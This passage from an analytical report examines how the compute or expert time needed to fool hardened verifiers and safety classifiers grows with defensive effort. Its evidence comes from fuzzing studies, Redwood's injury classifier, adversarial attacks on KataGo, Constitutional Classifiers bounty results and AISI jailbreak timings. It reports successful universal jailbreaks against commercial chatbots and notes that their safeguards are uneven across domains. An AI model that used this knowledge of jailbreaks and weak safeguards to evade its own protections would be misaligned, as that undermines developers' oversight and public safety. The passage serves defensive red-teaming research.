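| 100,000 attempts | 272 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million attempts | 2.2 million | 100,000 | 100 |

If exploits' discovery rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and an attempt takes both sides the same compute, the offense-defense slope on logarithmic axes is 1. In this model, the slopes below 1 that Howe and colleagues measured would mean that rare exploits outnumber common ones. A slope of 0.5 would require about 3.2 times as many exploits for each tenfold drop in discovery rate.

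Real attackers' searches probably overlap only partly with those of the defender's testers. If 10% of an attacker's initial discovery rate comes from exploits outside the testers' search, no amount of testing can raise the attack cost more than tenfold. The measured cost also depends on who is attacking. If a new team finds every exploit half as fast as the previous team, the measured cost doubles even though the verifier hasn't changed.

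The model also guarantees a minimum attack cost when attackers search the same way as the defender. Each exploit adds at most 1/(2.72 × T) to the remaining rate, whatever its discovery rate, so the attack cost is at least 2.72 × T / N if the verifier started with N exploits. The 272 attempts in the table are exactly this minimum for 1,000 exploits. But the defender has to know N to use the guarantee, and nobody knows how many exploits a proof grader has.

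A learned verifier may not fit the model well, because retraining changes all of its weights. One hardening round could remove a whole family of similar exploits, which would make the compute needed for an attack rise faster than in the table. It could also create new exploits.

### Evidence from software testing

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson argues that large software programs behave like the case with evenly spread rates, so the time to the next failure grows in proportion to the time already spent on testing. He cites Adams, who studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found in 1985 that a system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it can run for 100,000 hours between failures.

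Anderson also describes an extreme case with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker finds one after about 1,000 hours. If the attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and the defender for 10 million, the defender finds about 10,000 bugs in the first year, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1%. (Anderson earlier gave these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, both ten times too high for these rates.) After ten years the chance is still below 10%, and the time the attacker needs to find a bug has risen from 1,000 hours to 1,105. Raising that time tenfold would take the defender 230 years.

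If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs 100,000 hours instead of 1,000, which 100 volunteers could supply in a year. The chance that the defender has already fixed the bug they find is still 1%. This is the flat early part of the equal-rates case, where the defender can do 10,000 times as much work as the attacker and gain almost nothing. A proof grader with a huge number of very rare exploits would have the same problem.

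Making flaws harder to find doesn't necessarily help the defender. Anderson shows that when the rates at which flaws are found are evenly spread, making each flaw take seven times as long for both sides to find has no net effect. The attacker works more slowly, but the defender has also patched fewer flaws. Limiting outsiders to queries therefore gives a company an advantage only if its own tests of the grader use full access to the weights.

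Software testing also has examples of an attacker who searches elsewhere. Anderson points out that after one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second tester may quickly find several more bugs.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, directly measured how much computation it takes to find new flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program automatically generated inputs until something goes wrong. They ran two popular fuzzing tools on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate what more machines would find, they rescaled the discovery times in their data, halving them for each doubling of machines.

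Each doubling of the number of machines uncovered roughly the same number of new flaws within a fixed time. In tests on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, this rule explained over 97% of the variation. Finding the same flaws again took much less compute, and twice as many machines found them in half the time. Checking that a new version of a grader withstands last year's exploits takes similarly little compute, but it is a poor guide to how much compute the next new exploit will require.

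In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google uses 100 times as many machines as before, finds five new critical bugs, and fixes them. An attacker with 100 times as many machines as Google now uses would find at most five more. They say an attacker with only twice as many machines as Google would have at most a 15% chance of finding any. But five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, so under their own rule the chance seems closer to 50%.

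### A text classifier and a Go program

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tested hardening on a learned verifier with 304 million parameters. Given an excerpt from a story, the verifier classified whether the next sentence described an injury to a character. An exploit was a sentence that described an injury but was classified as harmless. The team trained the classifier first on exploits that contractors wrote by hand, then on machine paraphrases of these, and finally on exploits that contractors wrote with the help of a software tool.

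Contractors then attacked all the versions with the tool. Each contractor got a random version each day without knowing which one, and each version received about the same total working time. This kept the attackers' budget and skill constant across versions. The average time per exploit doubled, from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the final one. In a smaller test without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the true increase could be between 1.5-fold and 3.5-fold.

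The increase did not come from rejecting more sentences. Both the original and the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary text and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. The classifier also showed some evidence of general resistance, because attacks with the tool already took longer after the first two rounds, before it had trained on any exploits made with the tool. Most exploits that fooled the final version also fooled the earlier versions, which suggests that training removed old exploits without creating many new ones.

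But the contractors kept using a kind of attack that the classifier had trained on. Against the final version, they mostly found borderline cases, such as a death that the text only implied. Members of the research team, using the same tool but different ideas about where to look, found sentences that described injuries directly. The 26 minutes therefore measure how long these contractors took, and a more inventive attacker might find a more serious failure in less time.

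A doubling is also very weak evidence of what further hardening would achieve. Two versions of the model of remaining exploits fit the measured doubling exactly, but they give different results if the defender had searched ten times as long. If all exploits were equally hard to find, the time per exploit would have risen from 13 minutes to about 220 hours. With evenly spread rates, it would have risen to about three and a half hours.

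Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, measured the compute used by both attacker and defender while hardening KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. KataGo isn't a verifier, but the attacks made it misjudge positions that amateurs judge correctly. Before hardening, an adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days beat it in 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained that adversary further against the new KataGo. The final adversary won 59% of games at the same search level after 7,337 GPU-days, including training against earlier versions. A fresh adversary that had never played those versions won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, after 1,401 GPU-days, or 5% of the compute used to produce the hardened program. At 4,096 steps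 it won only 4%, and more training had stopped helping. Hardening had therefore increased the compute needed for an attack, mainly when KataGo searched more. In three rounds, the continued adversary did poorly against the version it had trained against, but the final adversary beat those versions too, so the apparent gains in those rounds came from weak attackers. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) had also found that an adversary trained further could beat a hardened KataGo again, using more compute for each point of win rate. That paper suggests that much more adversarial training might make the attack infeasible.

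### Expert hours against deployed safeguards

The longest records of attack cost come from the safeguards of commercial chatbots. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a system at Anthropic in which one learned verifier screens the user's messages and another screens the chatbot's replies. They offered 405 people up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

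If every hour had the same chance of success, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would give us 95% confidence that these testers would need at least 1,570 hours on average to find one. One report had looked like a success, but a software error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. This result therefore applies only to the classifiers, and a real attacker could also have used that error.

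Human testers spent thousands of hours on a prototype that refused far more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers, but the results of the human testing do not apply to it.

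A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported attacks on a system of the same basic design. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found only one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours, against a new design in which the classifier reads each reply together with the user's message.

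The almost fourfold rise in hours is based only on the people who succeeded. Across all testers, the old system took about 174,000 queries per universal jailbreak (695,000 in total) and the new one took 226,000, an increase of only 30%. The new system's figure is based on a single success.

Cunningham and colleagues also counted less complete jailbreaks, which answered at least six of the eight questions. There were 13 for the old system and 2 for the new one, and the rate per query fell by about half. If both systems were equally robust and the successes independent, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different chat models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt this made much difference.

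A third version checked every exchange with a small classifier and sent only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Testers found these less complete jailbreaks at the same rate as for the second system, but the average time to find one was only 33 hours. None of the jailbreaks from the bounty program answered all the questions in full detail, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The questions and the reward scheme had also changed, so neither the 33 hours nor the unchanged rate can be compared cleanly with the results for the earlier systems.

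The final system withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. The same calculation as before gives a minimum of about 570 hours per jailbreak. This is lower than the prototype's 1,570 hours only because the test was shorter, so the two results can't be ranked. The final system also flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used less than a fortieth of the second system's compute. Its robustness therefore did not come from refusing more requests or using more compute for each answer.

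Techniques that evade a classifier can also make the chat model less accurate, which matters to an attacker who needs a useful answer. Two of the techniques that evaded the old classifiers reduced the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

AISI's records cover safeguards from several companies. The rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours of expert time, described earlier, was between two models released six months apart, and only for certain kinds of harmful request. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's team of attackers, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team still broke every system it tested. He attributes the gains to the companies' investment in safeguards, because a model's general capability had almost no relation to how well it resisted jailbreaks (R² of 0.097).

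These gains were also narrow. Davies says a jailbreak of one model took about 5 hours for requests related to biological weapons but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single estimate of the time needed to jailbreak that model could therefore be off by a factor of about 30, depending on what the attacker wants.

The most recent figure suggests that attack time may have stopped rising, at least for hacking requests. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the GPT-5.5 test mentioned earlier. But the team's methods had improved in the meantime. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Six hours with better tools may involve far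 more searching than seven hours did before, so the safeguards could have improved even though the attack time did not rise.

Timm and colleagues avoided this problem by testing successive versions of a model with the same collection of attacks. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology that experts could assemble fell from 10 to 0. In the other four fields, the number stayed about the same or rose, and a random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer model, so the biology safeguards had improved without any general gain in resistance.

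For the other two companies with successive versions in the test, a fixed collection of attacks can't show whether the attack cost rose between versions, because it produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak, found by other attackers, that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those successors.

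### Checks that separate the explanations

A defender can find out which explanation is right by training a new adversary from scratch with a budget as large as that of the defender's own search. In the model of remaining exploits, if the defender has hardened a grader with a million attempts and all exploits were equally hard to find, another million attempts would most likely find nothing. With evenly spread rates, they would find about seven exploits, and an attacker who searched elsewhere would find one within about 100 attempts.

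The adversary has to be new because one carried over from an earlier round may get stuck near exploits that no longer work, as some of the Go adversaries did. OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment used new adversaries and attack cost mostly rose, so this result is the closest evidence for proof graders.

Two independent teams can also estimate how many exploits are left. Suppose both attack the same version of the grader, the first finds 40 kinds of exploit, the second finds 30, and 24 are in both sets. The first team found 80% of the second team's exploits (24/30), which suggests that its 40 are about 80% of all the kinds that exist, for a total of about 50. If only two were in both sets, the estimate would be 600. Both estimates are probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easiest exploits.

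The defender should also test the verifier against other types of attack. Howe and colleagues' classifiers lost much of their protection when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the input to the front. A company that hardened its proof grader against hidden gaps in algebra could test it on hidden gaps in geometry, false statements presented as theorems, or text unrelated to the proof. The compute needed to fool the grader is at most the smallest amount that any of the tested attacks needed.

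A third check is to plot the attack cost against the defender's total compute instead of the number of rounds. With evenly spread rates, if each round lasts until the defender has patched 23 exploits, each round multiplies both the total search and the attack cost by ten, which looks like exponential progress when plotted by round. If each round instead lasts for 100,000 attempts, the attack cost doubles in the second round but rises by only 11% in the tenth. The grader is the same in both cases, and when plotted against total compute, both sets of points lie on the same line with a slope of 1.

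Outside testers usually can't compare attacker effort with defender compute. AISI can time its own experts' attacks, but only the developer knows how much compute went into the safeguards. Without that number, a rise in attack time from 10 minutes to 7 hours could mean that hardening has become more efficient or that the developer used 40 times as much compute on it.

The defender also has to check that the grader still accepts correct proofs. A grader that randomly rejects half of the proofs it would otherwise accept doubles the compute an attacker needs, but every exploit still works half the time. The classifier that Ziegler and colleagues hardened passed this check, and so did Anthropic's final system, but the prototype with the most impressive testing record failed it.

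For any of these comparisons, a tester needs about 33 independent exploits of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the attack cost. If a grader takes 10,000 attempts to fool, 33 exploits take 330,000 attempts, or about 8 million trillion FLOPs at the earlier figure of 24 trillion per attempt. Anthropic's comparison of its first two designs had far fewer exploits, with four universal jailbreaks for one design and one for the other.
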